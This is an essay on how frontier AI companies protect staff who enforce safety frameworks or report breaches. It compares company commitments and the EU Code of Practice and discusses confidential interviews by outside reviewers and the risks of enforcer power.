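The May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying it. In it, Anthropic promised to protect staff who did so from retaliation and to send reports about the officer's own conduct to members of the board. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

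The weak point is that the officer who receives complaints also approves decisions to train and deploy models, as Stelling and colleagues note. They add that it is unclear whether the post exists to make decisions or to challenge them. An evaluator who thinks Anthropic wrongly approved a model might have to complain to the person who approved it, although she could argue that her complaint was about the officer's conduct and should go to the board.

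Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report a possible breach of the code, company policy or the law. This rule probably protects workers who report breaches of Google DeepMind's safety framework. The framework is less useful to an evaluator. It refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so she would have to find out who could overrule her manager.

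The table compares seven companies' promises. The percentages come from Stelling and colleagues, who gave 0% for no mention of a subject and 100% for an exemplary commitment. The last column adds the Future of Life Institute's scores on non-disparagement agreements.

| Company | Speak-up culture | Executive risk officer | Challenge to management | Board risk committee | Non-disparagement statement |
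|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 10 of 10 |
| G42 | 90% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | Not rated |
| Microsoft | 75% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | Not rated |
| xAI | 75% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0 of 10 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 7 of 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 7 of 10 |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 10% or less | 0 of 10 |

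No company does well on every measure. OpenAI has the strongest committee structure in the table but a low score for speaking up, and xAI shows nearly the opposite pattern. xAI promises in writing to protect employees who report breaches of its framework, but under the framework they have hardly anyone with independent authority to report to.

Some companies' scores are misleading. OpenAI lost points because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate, although the policy itself makes that promise. SaferAI, the organisation behind the percentages, helped write G42's framework, which the researchers disclose. They assessed Anthropic's framework before the company replaced it in February 2026. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had committed in writing to sharing such results.

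The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a broader commitment than any of these policies. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under Measure 8.3 of the safety and security chapter, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The measure's examples include yearly notices to workers about the whistleblower policy and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

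The code's examples of a healthy culture also include not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Its definition of retaliation is usefully broad and includes negative evaluations and a hostile working environment. But a company could argue that non-retaliation is only one possible indicator of a healthy culture and not a separate duty. The example also concerns information given to the authorities, while most of what an internal enforcer writes goes to her manager. She would have to rely on vaguer examples, such as letting staff challenge decisions.

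### Interviewing staff without exposing them

Outside reviewers can check whether a company keeps such promises. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for third-party reviews of whether a company follows its safety framework. The least ambitious uses only high-level material such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements. A reviewer would learn from these who is supposed to approve a launch, but not whether anyone dares to object. Staff interviews begin at the middle level.

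A reviewer could protect the people she interviews by speaking to everyone on a team, or to a random selection, so that an invitation reveals nothing. She could ask them all the same questions and use the answers as leads. If an evaluator says that a team skipped a test in March, the reviewer can request the launch records for the whole spring and cite those in her findings without naming the evaluator. This won't protect the evaluator if only two people knew about the skipped test, and the reviewer should warn interviewees of this risk before they start.

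Security rules make confidential interviews harder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. To protect trade secrets, a company might give them its own laptops, escort them round the building, log what they do and screen their notes before they leave. These are sensible precautions against theft, but the company could also learn from them who said what. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised an outside team desks, company laptops and ongoing access, so the problem is no longer hypothetical. The company could let the team hold interviews elsewhere and keep separate notes, and have an outside lawyer check those notes for technical secrets.

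The reviewer can't promise complete secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with interview notes. Hiring a law firm might prevent this, because attorney-client privilege can protect what staff tell its lawyers. But the privilege normally belongs to the company that hired the firm, so the company could keep an employee's account out of court even if she wanted to use it.

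When the reviewer doesn't need to know what any individual did, a randomised-response survey can be used. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person did anything. If 400 employees are asked whether they have kept quiet about a breach and 260 say yes, about 200 of those answers came from people who tossed heads. That leaves about 60 of the 200 people who answered truthfully, or 30%, who had kept quiet. Chance could easily move that figure to 21% or 39%. With 40 employees and the same proportions, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 60%, so the method is of little use for a single safety team.

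Staff may still censor themselves, even with a careful reviewer. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, doubt that anything will change, and the wish to keep a well-paid job as reasons. They cite research suggesting that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share the reward, and a rising share price is such a reward. Employees may also worry about the law, since telling a reviewer that their team knew of a danger could create evidence of negligence, and describing a model in detail could breach a confidentiality agreement.

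The last worry has become more serious since October 2026. Tomek Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI describes the dismissals differently, but an employee invited to talk to METR may not want to risk her job to find out which account is right. Before the interview, a company could give her a written list of the subjects she may discuss and a written promise not to treat her answers as a breach. Homewood and colleagues also suggest explaining exactly what confidentiality agreements cover.

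If employees doubt that reporting a problem will change anything, the remedy is a reviewer who can escalate serious findings. METR's public account of a three-week trial inside Anthropic describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal to fix the problems it found, though Anthropic acted quickly on some of them. Charnock and colleagues consider sending unresolved findings to a senior safety executive, then to an independent body such as the board, and in the gravest cases to a government agency. They also want outside evaluators to control what those evaluators publish. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI, the company could redact almost any non-public information from their report, so an employee might reasonably wonder whether her evidence would be left in.

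### Slow decisions, bad enforcers and abuse of power

The most obvious drawback of protecting enforcers is delay. Getting two signatures takes longer than getting one, and a board committee may not meet for weeks. Delay can be dangerous, for example when the company needs to fix a security flaw that attackers are already using. A company can let staff release such a fix immediately and review it within a day or two. For ordinary launches, deadlines should bind both the evaluator and the launch team. An evaluator's hold might lapse after two weeks unless the committee extends it, but the two weeks should start only when she has the final version of the model. Otherwise, the launch team could use up her review time by delivering the model late.

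Consent rules may also keep incompetent people in important jobs. Directors who rarely see an evaluator's work may hesitate to remove someone who presents every criticism as retaliation. A fixed term limits the damage because the company can let a poor head of testing go when it ends, without having to prove anything. But with one-year terms like those on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a chief executive who found a member troublesome would not have to wait long to replace them. A term of four or five years would be safer. Making it non-renewable would remove the temptation to please management in the hope of another term, although the head would still have to think about her next job.

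Some enforcers will abuse their power. An enforcer could delay a rival's project and informally exempt a friend's, or might use a safety rule to fight a decision she dislikes for other reasons. The teams that enforcers check need a right to appeal to someone outside both reporting lines, who should decide quickly and give written reasons. The hold should stay in place during the appeal, because otherwise every team would appeal routinely. If the appeal body kept reversing an enforcer's decisions, she would also find it harder to claim that a later dismissal was unrelated to the quality of her work.

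Appeals review only the launches that an enforcer blocked. Suppose two evaluators each review 100 similar launches, 16 of which need a delay. The stricter one delays 20 launches, 14 of them correctly, and misses two dangerous ones. The more lenient one delays only five, all correctly, and misses 11. If the company judges them by their delays, the lenient evaluator has a perfect record and the strict one is wrong 30% of the time. To find the dangerous launches they missed, the company would also have to recheck some of the approved ones. Rechecking a random fifth would turn up about two of the lenient evaluator's mistakes and probably none of the strict one's, which is suggestive but too little evidence to dismiss anyone. Over several years, or with a larger sample, the difference would become hard to dispute.
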